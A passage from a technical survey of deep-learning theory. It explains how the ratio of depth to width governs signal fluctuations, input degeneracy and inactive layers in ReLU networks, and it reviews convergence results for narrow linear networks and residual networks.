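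The same contrast appears in classification. Li and colleagues compare the width they require for ReLU networks, $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, with the $1/\gamma^{6L+4}$ required in a 2025 bound by Taheri and colleagues for smooth activations. With a margin of $\gamma=0.1$ and ten hidden layers, the two widths are $10^{24}$ and $10^{64}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The depth-to-width ratio

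The randomness of the initial weights compounds from layer to layer. Take one input and He initialisation with zero biases. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an independent random factor

$$\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^m\sigma(g_j)^2,\qquad g_j\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Since $\sigma(g)^2$ has mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac54$, the factor has mean 1 and variance $5/m$. Over $L$ layers this gives

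$$\frac{\mathbb E\|h_L\|^4}{(\mathbb E\|h_L\|^2)^2}=\Big(1+\frac5m\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/m}.$$

The randomness in the final signal therefore depends on depth and width mainly through their ratio $L/m$. For 100 hidden layers:

| Width $m$ | $L/m$ | Standard deviation of $\lVert h_L\rVert^2$, relative to its mean | Median, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
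| 100 | 1 | 11 | 0.08 |

At width 100, a few networks with enormous signals keep the mean constant, while in a typical network the signal has almost disappeared.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that the kernel of a random ReLU network fluctuates in the same way. For its diagonal entries,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5L/m},$$

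where $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. The exponent is the same because the gradient for one layer combines the signal arriving from the layers below with the sensitivity of the output to the layers above, and so collects nearly all the same random factors. If the layers have different widths $m_\ell$, the ratio $L/m$ becomes $\sum_\ell1/m_\ell$. One layer of 10 neurons then contributes as much as 100 layers of 1,000.

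By contrast, the mean of $K(x,x)$ does not depend on the width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) likewise finds no finite-width corrections on the diagonal for scale-invariant activations such as ReLU. There are corrections for general pairs of inputs, and the paper's first-order formulas match the statistics of sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

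Hanin and Nica also show that the kernel moves during training. After one SGD step of size $\eta$ on the single example $x$, with squared loss, the mean change satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta K(x,x)]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]}\asymp\eta\,\frac{L^2}{md}\,e^{5L/m}.$$

At fixed depth this vanishes like $1/m$. With their scaling of the weights, the kernel grows in proportion to $L$, so stable training needs a step size of order $1/L$. One such step changes the kernel by a relative amount of order $(L/m)\,e^{5L/m}/d$, which does not vanish if $L/m$ and the input dimension $d$ stay fixed.

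The infinite-width argument requires a kernel that starts close to a fixed matrix and stays there, but at fixed $L/m$ the kernel does neither. This does not prove that training fails, since the formulas cover only the diagonal of the kernel, at random initialization and for a batch of one. Hanin and Nica conjecture that a small but positive ratio could even be useful, because the network would be stable enough to train while its kernel could still adapt to the data. The convergence theorems for ReLU do not cover this regime, because a width of $L^{12}$ makes $L/m$ equal to $L^{-11}$, which is practically zero.

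How much depth matters also depends on the architecture. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) studies this question for convolutional networks and reviews the known cases. In residual networks with suitable scaling, it makes no difference whether width or depth goes to infinity first. In linear recurrent networks, which reuse one weight matrix at every step, deviations already appear when the depth is proportional to $\sqrt m$.

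### Deep layers make inputs look alike

Random ReLU layers also reduce the differences between inputs. If two inputs have correlation $\rho$ (the cosine of the angle between them), an infinitely wide layer changes it to

$$\rho'=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi},$$

which is the ratio $G_{12}/G_{11}$ of the kernel entries computed earlier for two inputs. Orthogonal inputs start at 0, and their correlation rises to about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 in the first three layers. It reaches 0.87 after ten layers and 0.996 after a hundred. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even orthogonal inputs produce features that point in broadly similar directions.

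When the angle $\theta_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ is small, the map is $\theta_{\ell+1}\approx\theta_\ell-\theta_\ell^2/(3\pi)$, so $\theta_\ell\approx3\pi/\ell$ in deep layers. The normalised features of two inputs therefore end up a distance of order $1/L$ apart, however different the inputs are. This explains why Allen-Zhu and colleagues can preserve a separation $\phi$ only if $\phi$ is at most of order $1/L$.

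At finite width the angle shrinks faster. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derive the approximation

$$\frac{\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}}{\sin^2\theta_\ell}\approx\exp\Big(-\frac{2\theta_\ell}{3\pi}-\frac2m\Big).$$

The term $2/m$ makes the angle decay exponentially with depth, roughly like $e^{-L/m}$. It exceeds the other term in the exponent once $\theta_\ell$ falls below $3\pi/m$, at a depth of about $m$. So when the depth is comparable to the width, the infinite-width formula seriously underestimates how similar the inputs become. In 5,000 simulated networks of width 256, the average angle over 30 layers closely matched the finite-width formula.

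Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets, and found lower test accuracy where the formula predicted a smaller angle. Each run lasted only one pass through the data, so the lower accuracy could reflect either slow training or a worse final result.

For two orthogonal inputs and 100 layers, the normalised matrix $HH^\top$ of last-layer features has eigenvalues of about 1.996 and 0.004, so training only the output weights would shrink the difference between the two residuals more than 500 times more slowly than their sum. Any proof that relies on $\sigma_{\min}(H)$, as Nguyen's does, therefore weakens with depth.

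The whole tangent kernel behaves quite differently. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proves that for distinct inputs on the unit sphere, none the exact opposite of another, the infinite-width ReLU kernel approaches

$$\tfrac14\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\tfrac34 I$$

as the depth grows, after scaling its diagonal to 1. Its smallest eigenvalue is $\tfrac34$, however close together the inputs started.

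The hidden layers keep the kernel well conditioned because gradients also depend on which neurons are active, so two inputs with almost identical features can still have clearly different gradients. When the features of two inputs are at angle $\theta$, their active neurons in a layer overlap only partly, which multiplies the correlation of their backward signals by $1-\theta/\pi$. With $\theta_k\approx3\pi/k$, the factor for layer $k$ is about $1-3/k$, and the product over layers $\ell$ to $L$ is about $(\ell/L)^3$. Averaging this product over all layers $\ell$ gives $\int_0^1u^3\,du=\tfrac14$, the off-diagonal entry of the limit.

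Good conditioning helps training but may not help prediction. In the same limit, the kernel between a new input and every training example is also $\tfrac14$. Kernel regression starting from zero therefore predicts $\sum_iy_i/(n+3)$ for every new input, which is almost the average label, even though it fits the training set exactly. This calculation takes the width to infinity before the depth, so it does not apply at fixed $L/m$, where the kernel is random.

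### Exponential training time in narrow linear networks

For networks without ReLU, the effect of depth on training time is known much more precisely. With one neuron per layer, a linear network computes $f(x)=w_{L+1}\cdots w_2w_1x$. On one example with $x=1$ and label $-1$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(w_{L+1}\cdots w_1+1\big)^2 .$$

Every local minimum of this loss is global, but *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that full-batch gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the depth $L$, with probability exponentially close to one.

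Shamir's main theorem concerns independent weights with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard scale for width one. Their product has mean square 1 but is typically tiny. For 50 Gaussian weights, the mean absolute value of the product is about $10^{-5}$, and the median is far smaller. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is exponentially small too. Shamir shows that the gradient stays exponentially small throughout a small ball around the starting point, where the loss is still far from its minimum. Leaving the ball takes exponentially many steps, even with step sizes as large as $e^{cL}$ for some constant $c>0$.

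Starting every weight near 1 does not help with this label. The product has to change from positive to negative, so all the weights shrink together, and by the time they reach $3/4$ the product is only $(3/4)^{L+1}$. Progress then almost stops until one weight becomes negative. Shamir proves a nearly matching upper bound on the convergence time, so gradient descent eventually converges.

In higher dimensions, a matrix can change into another without passing through zero. Shamir tested products of two to eight $25\times25$ matrices with the target $-I$. Training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth when the matrices were initialized as standard Gaussians or very close to the identity, but not when they were initialized with more noise around the identity. Exponential training times were not particularly common with other objectives.

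Du and Hu prove that gradient descent converges quickly on deep linear networks with standard Gaussian initial weights if the network is wide enough. For a single output and depth $L$, the width $m$ must be about $Lr\kappa^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the best solution. Here $r$ is the rank of the input data and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. Full-batch gradient descent then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in about $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, as in ordinary linear regression, and this number doesn't depend on depth. When $m$ is well above $L$, the products of random matrices neither vanish nor explode, and each weight matrix has to move only a distance of order $1/L$.

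With Gaussian initialization, a width nearly proportional to the depth $L$ is also necessary. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that if no layer of a linear network is wider than order $L^{1-\delta}$, for some $\delta>0$, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss barely changes for the first $e^{cL^\delta}$ steps. If the initial matrices are instead random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, the required width does not depend on $L$.

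Part of this also holds for ReLU networks. The length of a single signal is again reliable only if $m$ is well above $L$, and the variance per layer is $5/m$, compared with $2/m$ in a linear network. A chain of single ReLU neurons without biases has the same gradient as the linear chain while every neuron is active, and zero gradient if any neuron is inactive.

Du and Hu's proof for linear networks does not carry over to ReLU networks because it doesn't account for neurons switching or inputs becoming alike. No one has proven that a width nearly proportional to $L$ is enough for fast training of ReLU networks, and the lower bound of Hu and colleagues does not show that more is necessary. At $L=100$, the factor $L^{12}$ in the ReLU theorem is $10^{24}$, while the corresponding factor for linear networks is 100.

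## When does great depth make training fail?

A ReLU network that is deep enough for its width almost certainly starts training with an inactive layer, which outputs zero on every input. SGD can then fit only a constant. Cheridito and colleagues use this fact to prove their non-convergence theorem, but their proof requires enormous depth for all but the narrowest networks. At depth $L$, a width slightly above $\log_2 L$ is enough to make an inactive layer unlikely at the start of training.

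### The non-convergence theorem

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers of at most $m$ neurons each. (Cheridito and colleagues count $D=L+1$ affine layers and write $W$ for the largest width.) The initial weights and biases are independent, and each is negative with probability at least $p>0$. SGD runs from $N$ independent starts, with any step sizes, any minibatches and any number of steps. Any rule may then pick the final weights $\hat\theta$ from all the steps of all the runs. Let $k=m(m+1)$, which is the largest possible number of parameters entering a hidden layer after the first, and choose $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If

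$$L-1\ \ge\ k\,|\log p|\,p^{-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\ \le\ |\log\kappa|\,(1-p^k)^{-(L-2)},$$

then for every bounded target $f^*$

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min\big\{\mathbb E_X|f_{\hat\theta}(X)-f^*(X)|,\,1\big\}\Big]\ \ge\ \kappa\,\min\Big\{\inf_{b\in\mathbb R}\mathbb E|b-f^*(X)|,\,1\Big\}.$$

So the expected error on new data, capped at 1, is at least $\kappa$ times the error of the best constant prediction.

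For the proof, suppose every weight and bias entering hidden layer $\ell\ge2$ is negative. The incoming features $h_{\ell-1}$ are ReLU outputs, so none is negative. Each entry of $W_\ell h_{\ell-1}+b_\ell$ is therefore negative, and $h_\ell=0$ for every input $x$. The network's output is then the same for every $x$, so its error is at least that of the best constant. The argument excludes the first hidden layer because the coordinates of $x$ can be negative.

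SGD cannot leave this state. A small change to the parameters of layer $\ell$ keeps the layer's pre-activations negative, so it does not change the output on any example. The gradient with respect to these parameters is therefore exactly zero on every minibatch. By induction, SGD never changes them, and training can adjust only the network's constant output.

Noise added directly to the weights could make an inactive layer active again. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) simulates training with this noise on networks with three neurons per layer, and therefore does not treat an inactive network as permanently inactive.

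It remains to calculate how often this happens. All the parameters entering a given layer start negative with probability at least $p^k$. There are $L-1$ hidden layers after the first, with separate parameters, so the chance that none of them starts this way is at most $(1-p^k)^{L-1}$. The restarts are independent, which gives

$$\mathbb P(\text{all }N\text{ runs are stuck})\ \ge\ \Big[1-\big(1-p^{m(m+1)}\big)^{L-1}\Big]^N .$$

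If all runs are stuck, every candidate for $\hat\theta$ is a constant network, and no selection rule can do better.

The two conditions of the theorem make this probability at least $\kappa$. To see this, put $\varepsilon=(1-p^k)^{L-1}$. Since $1-x<e^{-x}$ for $x>0$, the condition on the depth gives $\varepsilon<e^{-(L-1)p^k}\le p^k$. It follows that

$$|\log(1-\varepsilon)|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\ <\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-p^k}=(1-p^k)^{L-2}.$$

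The condition on $N$ then gives $N|\log(1-\varepsilon)|\le|\log\kappa|$, which is the same as $(1-\varepsilon)^N\ge\kappa$.

A single inactive neuron can sometimes recover. In *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, Shin and Karniadakis (2019) call a neuron tentatively dead if changes in earlier layers could reactivate it, and permanently dead otherwise, for example if all its incoming parameters are negative. They show that once a whole layer is inactive, no inactive neuron anywhere in the network can recover. Single inactive neurons are far more common than inactive layers, and *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) bases a separate theorem on them.

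### How deep is deep enough?

If each parameter is equally likely to be positive or negative, $p=\tfrac12$. The proof uses only the signs of the weights, so their scale doesn't matter. At width 2, $k=6$ and $p^k=1/64$, so the depth condition is $L-1\ge6\cdot64\cdot\log2\approx266.2$. It first holds at $L=268$ hidden layers, or $D=269$. At that depth, the chance that a start has no all-negative layer is at most 1.5%, and the chance that 45 restarts all fail is at least 50%. At twice that depth, the chance that 3,000 restarts all fail is also at least 50%.

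At width 10, $k=110$ and the theorem requires a depth of about $10^{35}$. For a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the lower bound on the probability that training starts out stuck is about $10^{-3038}$.

The theorem therefore matters mainly for claims about networks whose width and depth can grow in any way. If the target is not constant, SGD with a fixed number of restarts does not bring the error to zero along a sequence of networks whose depth grows like $m^2\,2^{m(m+1)}$. A convergence guarantee must either restrict how fast depth grows relative to width or let the number of restarts grow, as the other half of the 2020 theorem does.

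### Sharper estimates

A layer can be inactive without having only negative parameters, so the true probability is higher than this bound. To bound it from above, follow one non-zero input through the network. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are symmetric or zero, a layer of $m$ neurons is off on this input with probability $2^{-m}$, so the input gets through all $L$ layers with probability $(1-2^{-m})^L$. If one input gets through, no layer is inactive. With this argument, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proved

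$$\mathbb P(\text{some layer starts inactive})\ \le\ 1-(1-2^{-m})^L\ \le\ L\,2^{-m}.$$

Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, combined this bound with the one from all-negative layers. For random symmetric biases, the two bounds are very far apart:

| Width $m$ | An active start has at least an even chance up to depth | An inactive start has at least an even chance from depth |
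|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 46 |
| 3 | 5 | 2,840 |
| 5 | 21 | $7\times10^8$ |
| 10 | 709 | $9\times10^{32}$ |

The true values are probably much closer to the first column of depths. Lu and colleagues also proved a bound for one-dimensional inputs and zero biases, which implies that the chance of an active start is at most $2(1-2^{-m})^{L-1}$. This decays with depth at the same rate as the guarantee. The features in each layer are multiples of one vector for all positive inputs and of another for all negative inputs. Eventually one of the two vectors becomes zero, or both point the same way, and from then on each layer outputs zero for every input with probability $2^{-m}$. Shin and Karniadakis proved that the same expression is an upper bound on the chance that a deep network can be trained.

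Something similar should happen with more input dimensions, because deep random layers make all inputs look alike, so a layer that is off on one input is likely to be off on the rest. Rister and Rubin argue that the probability that a network starts out active approaches $(1-2^{-m})^L$ as width and depth grow together, if the outputs vary less and less across inputs relative to their mean. In their simulations of networks with up to 256 layers, the probabilities did approach this value, but the relative variation did not fall as fast as they had assumed. The simulations therefore support their conclusion more than their argument for it.

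The bounds cover different initialisations:

| Result | Initial weights | Initial biases | Input dimension | Probability of an inactive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheridito and colleagues, 2020 | independent, each negative with probability at least $p$ | same as the weights | any | at least $1-(1-p^{m(m+1)})^{L-1}$ |
| Rister and Rubin, 2020 | independent, identical, symmetric | zero | $m$ | at least $1-(1-2^{-m^2})^{L-1}$ |
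| Lu and colleagues, 2019 | independent, symmetric | symmetric or zero | any | at most $1-(1-2^{-m})^L$ |
| Lu and colleagues, 2019 | independent, symmetric, such as Gaussian | zero | 1 | at least $1-2(1-2^{-m})^{L-1}$ |

The bound of Cheridito and colleagues applies to Jentzen and Welti's uniform initialisation on a cube, but it is vacuous for He initialisation with zero biases, where $p=0$ because a zero bias is never negative. Rister and Rubin's bound covers this case because it counts only the weights. None of the four bounds covers random orthogonal matrices, whose entries are not independent, but in simulations by Lu and colleagues these matrices produced inactive layers almost as often as He initialisation did.

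The upper bound implies that a width of $\log_2(L/\delta)$ keeps the probability of an inactive layer below $\delta$. For a thousand layers and a probability of 1%, 17 neurons per layer are enough. Stable signals require much more width, with $m$ well above $L$. With 100 layers of 20 neurons, the probability of an inactive layer is at most $10^{-4}$, but the depth-to-width ratio is 5, so the signal has nearly vanished in a typical network. An inactive layer is therefore rarely the cause when a network of this shape fails to train.

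This is also consistent with the convergence theorems for wide networks, because they hold with high probability over the random initialization and require a width of at least order $L^{12}$. Even for $L=2$, a width of $2^{12}$ makes the chance of an inactive layer less than $10^{-1200}$.

### What happens in training

Lu and colleagues used Adam to train 1,000 networks with nine hidden layers of two neurons to fit $|x|$. A single hidden layer of two neurons can represent this target exactly, as $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$. With He initialisation, the chance that such a deep network starts inactive is between 87% and 92% by their full formulas, and about 88% in simulation. Counting only networks that have a layer with all-negative weights gives a lower bound of 40%.

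After training, 93.6% of the networks were constant and 2.2% had learned the target. So about 6% of the networks, nearly half of those that started active, collapsed during training. The theorems do not cover these cases because they concern only the random initialization.

Dommel and Wegner (2025), in *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks*, saw the same effect with five inputs and the squared distance from the centre of a ball as the target. They trained ten networks of width 5 and depth 20. In most of them, the last hidden layer ended up inactive and the output was close to $3/16$, roughly the average label. At this size, at most 47% of symmetric random initializations have an inactive layer, so training probably switched off some layers, though ten runs are few. In their networks with two inputs, width 2 and depth 8, every neuron was either active on all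 sample points or inactive on all of them, consistent with the idea that deep layers respond to all inputs in the same way.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to spread the neurons evenly across the layers. Cheridito and colleagues note that, for a given depth and total number of neurons, equal widths minimise the probability of an all-negative layer. Equal widths also minimise the chance that a given input is lost. That chance is about 1% with ten layers of ten neurons, but just over 50% with nine layers of eleven and one layer of a single neuron, because the single neuron is off half the time.

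Another approach is to make the initial weights asymmetric. For each neuron after the first hidden layer, Lu and colleagues draw one randomly chosen incoming parameter from a positive distribution and the rest from a Gaussian. On the $|x|$ task, this reduced the share of collapsed networks from 93.6% to 40.3% and raised the share that learned the target from 2.2% to 37.3%. For a two-dimensional target and 19 hidden layers of four neurons each, the share of collapsed networks fell from 76.8% to 9.6%.

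Since every neuron now has a positive incoming parameter, the all-negative layers of the 2020 proof cannot occur. A layer can still be inactive if the negative terms outweigh the positive one. Lu and colleagues state that an inactive layer becomes certain as depth grows at fixed width, but the theorem they cite assumes that all of a neuron's parameters can be negative at once, which their scheme rules out.

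The problem persists in practice. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that a related asymmetric scheme made inactive networks much rarer but did not eliminate them. Lee, Kim and colleagues found in *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network* (2023) that existing schemes, including that of Lu and colleagues, performed poorly in extremely deep or narrow networks.

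A newer scheme does exclude inactive layers at the start. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, use random orthogonal matrices that map the all-ones vector to itself. If all layers have the same width and the biases are zero, then

$$\mathbf 1^\top W_\ell h_{\ell-1}=\mathbf 1^\top h_{\ell-1}.$$

The right-hand side is positive unless all the incoming features are zero, so at least one neuron in layer $\ell$ is on. An input that turns on at least one neuron in the first layer therefore does so in every layer, however deep and narrow the network is. This guarantee holds only at initialization, and training can still switch layers off.

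One can also use the training data to correct a random initialisation. Rister and Rubin pass the data through the network one layer at a time. If a layer is inactive on more than half of the examples that have reached it, they reverse the signs of all its parameters, which makes it active on those examples. At least half of the examples then survive each layer, so at least one reaches the output. This takes about as much computation as one forward pass over the data. Batch normalisation, which shifts each neuron's inputs to have mean zero over a minibatch, also prevents inactive layers, but in their simulations it did not increase the share of examples that reached the output.

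Shin and Karniadakis choose the biases from the data, so that each neuron switches on near a training input. Their method is for networks with one hidden layer and at least $n$ neurons. They tested it on a sum of two sine waves, with 500 neurons and 100 examples. It reached the lowest training error, although it ended with 17 inactive neurons, compared with 3 for He initialisation with zero biases and 127 with random biases. Avoiding inactive neurons is therefore not enough to ensure a low training error. With zero biases, all the neurons initially switch at the origin, and training got stuck before spreading them over the interval.

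Skip connections make an inactive layer mostly harmless, though they do not stop a layer from becoming inactive. If each layer adds its output to its input, an inactive layer passes its input on unchanged, and the gradient still reaches the layers before it. The network then behaves like one with fewer layers. Skip connections also help with unstable signals. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *How to Start Training* (2018) that the exponentially large fluctuations of deep plain networks do not occur in residual networks whose layers have the right scale. *Robust Training and Initialization of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) combines skip connections with a special initialisation and reports better results than with He initialisation for residual ReLU networks of up to 256 layers.

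## Can depth take the place of width?

Depth can take the place of width in networks with skip connections. Gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss in such a network even when it is barely wider than its input, if it is deep enough. In the proof, though, the layers act like the neurons of one very wide layer, and the trained network makes almost the same predictions as a shallow one. ReLU networks without skip connections have no such guarantee, because very deep, narrow ones usually have an inactive layer at initialization.

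### A narrow network with enough layers

E, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Gradient Descent Algorithm for a Deep Neural Network Model*, study a network that passes $d+1$ numbers from layer to layer, a vector $z_\ell\in\mathbb R^d$ and a running total $y_\ell$:

$$g_\ell=\sigma(B_\ell z_\ell+r_\ell y_\ell),\qquad z_{\ell+1}=x+C_\ell\,g_\ell,\qquad y_{\ell+1}=y_\ell+a_\ell^\top g_\ell .$$

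The network starts with $z_1=x$ and $y_1=0$ and outputs the final $y$. The vector $g_\ell$ holds the outputs of the layer's $m$ neurons. One skip connection runs from the input to every layer, so each layer receives a nearly exact copy of $x$. The other adds each layer's contribution to the output. The theorem puts no lower limit on $m$, so a single neuron per layer is enough. The network needs its width of $d+1$ only to carry the input and the running total $y$.

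At the start, $a_\ell$, $C_\ell$ and $r_\ell$ are zero, and the rows of $B_\ell$ are random vectors of length $1/\sqrt m$. Every layer therefore computes $\sigma(B_\ell x)$ from the original input, and the network outputs zero.

The required depth depends on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix with entries $\frac1n\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x_i)\,\sigma(w^\top x_j)]$, where $w$ is uniform on the unit sphere and the inputs have length 1. If

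$$L\ \gtrsim\ \max\big\{\lambda^{-3},\ \lambda^{-2}\log(n^2/\delta)\big\},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss shrinks geometrically to zero. The largest permitted step size is of order $\lambda/L$, with which a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\lambda^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent and gradient flow, for ReLU and any other activation with $\sigma(0)=0$ and slope at most 1.

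For ReLU, the diagonal entries of the matrix are $1/(2dn)$, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/(2dn)$ and the depth must be at least of order $d^3n^3$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=100$, the bound is $8\times10^{15}$ layers, ignoring constants. If two inputs are a small distance $\phi$ apart, $\lambda$ is at most about $\phi^2/(4dn)$, and the required depth grows to order $d^3n^3/\phi^6$.

Depth helps because the gradient with respect to $a_\ell$ is close to $g_\ell$ in every layer. These weights therefore contribute a sum over $mL$ random neurons to the tangent kernel, as in a single layer of $mL$ neurons. The term $\lambda^{-2}\log(n^2/\delta)$ makes the average over layers close to its expected value, and the term $\lambda^{-3}$ keeps it close during training. Each layer's parameters move by at most about $1/(\lambda L)$, which changes its features by at most about $1/(\lambda^2L)$, and this change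 in the features must be small compared with $\lambda$.

The same estimates limit what the network can learn. Compare it with the function

$$\tilde f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}a_\ell^\top\,\sigma\big(B_\ell(0)\,x\big),$$

where $a_\ell$ is the trained value and $B_\ell(0)$ the initial one. This is a random-feature model: one hidden layer of $mL$ neurons, with random hidden weights that never change. E and colleagues prove that the deep network differs from it by at most order $\lambda^{-3}L^{-3/2}$, at every input of length 1 and at every time during training. At the minimum depth, the difference is of order $\lambda^{3/2}$. They conclude that the deep network generalises no better than the random-feature model.

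They could not extend the proof to a standard ResNet, in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. They trained ResNets with one neuron per block and 2, 10 and 100 blocks to fit $\max(x_1,0)$. Training closely followed that of the same networks with frozen inner weights. As depth increased, the test error settled at a positive value, but adding an explicit penalty on the weights kept it very small.

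### Scaling the residual branches

In a standard ResNet, the size of each block's contribution determines whether signals stay bounded. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Theory of Learning Over-parameterized ResNet*, study ReLU blocks of the form

$$h_\ell=\sigma\big(h_{\ell-1}+\tau\,W_\ell h_{\ell-1}\big),$$

with weights of variance $2/m$ and a scale factor $\tau$. An ordinary layer follows the last block.

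Since $h_{\ell-1}$ has no negative entries, each block multiplies the expected squared length of the signal by a factor between $1+\tau^2$ and $1+2\tau^2$. With $\tau=1$, the expected squared length at least doubles at every block. With $\tau=1/\sqrt L$, the total factor after $L$ blocks lies between about $e$ and $e^2$, however deep the network is. With $\tau=1/L$, the total factor tends to 1 as $L$ grows.

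As with plain networks, multiplying the norms of the layers gives a useless bound. For 100 blocks with $\tau=0.1$, it allows the signal to grow by a factor of about $6\times10^{10}$, while the expected squared length grows by at most a factor of 7.2. The random matrices push the signal in unrelated directions, so $L$ pushes of relative size $1/\sqrt L$ add up to order 1, as in a random walk. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a martingale argument, for $\tau$ smaller than $1/\sqrt L$ by a factor of order $\log m$. The same bound applies to backpropagated gradients, since they pass through the same matrices.

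For any larger power, $\tau=L^{-1/2+c}$ with $c>0$, they prove that the expected squared length of the output exceeds $L^{2c}$. They infer that training fails for large $L$ because the gradients explode, but the theorem covers only the random initialisation.

Their convergence theorem covers full-batch gradient descent with squared loss. Leaving out logarithms, it requires a width of

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \max\Big\{L,\ \frac{n^{24}}{\phi^8}\max\{(\tau L)^{14},1\}\Big\}.$$

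The width bound of Allen-Zhu and colleagues for plain networks contains a factor of $L^{12}$. This factor becomes $L^7$ when $\tau=1/\sqrt L$ and disappears when $\tau=1/L$, though the condition $m\ge L$ remains. The number of steps, $n^6/\phi^2$, doesn't depend on depth at either scale. The width bound improves because the gradient of each block's weights contains a factor of $\tau$, which limits how much training one block disturbs the others.

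Greater depth no longer hurts the guarantee here, but it does not replace width, which must still be of order $n^{24}$. At $\tau=1/L$, the random contributions of all the blocks together change the signal by only about $1/\sqrt L$, so a very deep network initially computes nearly the same function as a network without the blocks. Zhang and colleagues compare training at this scale to training a two-layer network.

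For smooth activations the powers of $n$ are lower. Du and colleagues require a width of $n^4L^2$ for ResNets, ignoring the dependence on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, instead of one exponential in $L$. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) gives a width linear in $n$ for full-batch gradient descent if the depth exceeds a threshold independent of $n$ and $m$.

### Constant width in a standard ResNet

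*Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2022) keeps the width equal to the input dimension $d$ and uses depth to lower the loss. The blocks are $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+L^{-1/2}\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})$ with a smooth activation such as tanh, and the labels are vectors in $\mathbb R^d$. A network with depth $L$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ reaches a training loss of $\varepsilon$ in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps of full-batch gradient descent. Unlike in the kernel regime, the weights do not have to stay close to their initial values.

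The assumptions are severe. Inputs and labels must have length 1, and the inner product of any two inputs must be below $1/(8n)$, a condition that random inputs typically meet only when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The initial loss must also be tiny. Because the initial weights are of order $1/L$, a deep network of this kind starts very close to the identity map, $f_\theta(x)\approx x$. A small initial loss therefore means the labels nearly equal the inputs. Even with the most favourable constants, the mean squared distance between them can be at most about $5\times10^{-8}/(nd^{1/2})^2$. Cont and colleagues call their theorem local and consider a global one out of reach in this setting, since local minima are guaranteed to exist.

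The guarantees are much better for networks without an activation function. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) proves that gradient descent and SGD both reach the global minimum if all the hidden weights start at zero and suitable input and output matrices are kept fixed. A width equal to the input dimension plus the output dimension is enough at any depth. With random Gaussian input and output matrices, the required width is smaller than Du and Hu's for plain linear networks by a factor of order $\kappa L$, and it no longer depends on depth.

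*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) extends its analysis to deep linear ResNets with branches scaled by $1/L$. Under gradient flow, the loss decays exponentially at a rate that does not depend on depth. The result requires that the layer average of a margin conserved by the flow be bounded below, and that the size of the network's linear map stay bounded throughout training.

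| Source | Activation | Method | Branch scale | Width | Required depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | GD | $1/\sqrt L$ | $n^{24}L^7/\phi^8$ | any |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | GD | $1/L$ | $\max\{L,\,n^{24}/\phi^8\}$ | any |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | smooth | GD | $1/L$ | $n^4L^2$ | any |
| E and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU and others | GD, flow | branches start at zero | $d+1$ | $\lambda^{-3}$ |
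| Cont and colleagues, 2022 | smooth | GD | $1/\sqrt L$ | $d$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Zou, Long and Gu, 2020 | none (linear) | GD, SGD | branches start at zero | input plus output dimension | any |

### Infinitely deep networks

When each block contributes an amount of order $1/L$, a ResNet resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation. Euler's method approximates the solution of $dh/ds=F(h,s)$ by repeating $h\leftarrow h+\frac1LF(h,s)$, and each block takes one such step. As $L$ grows, the position $s=\ell/L$ of a layer becomes a continuous variable between 0 and 1.

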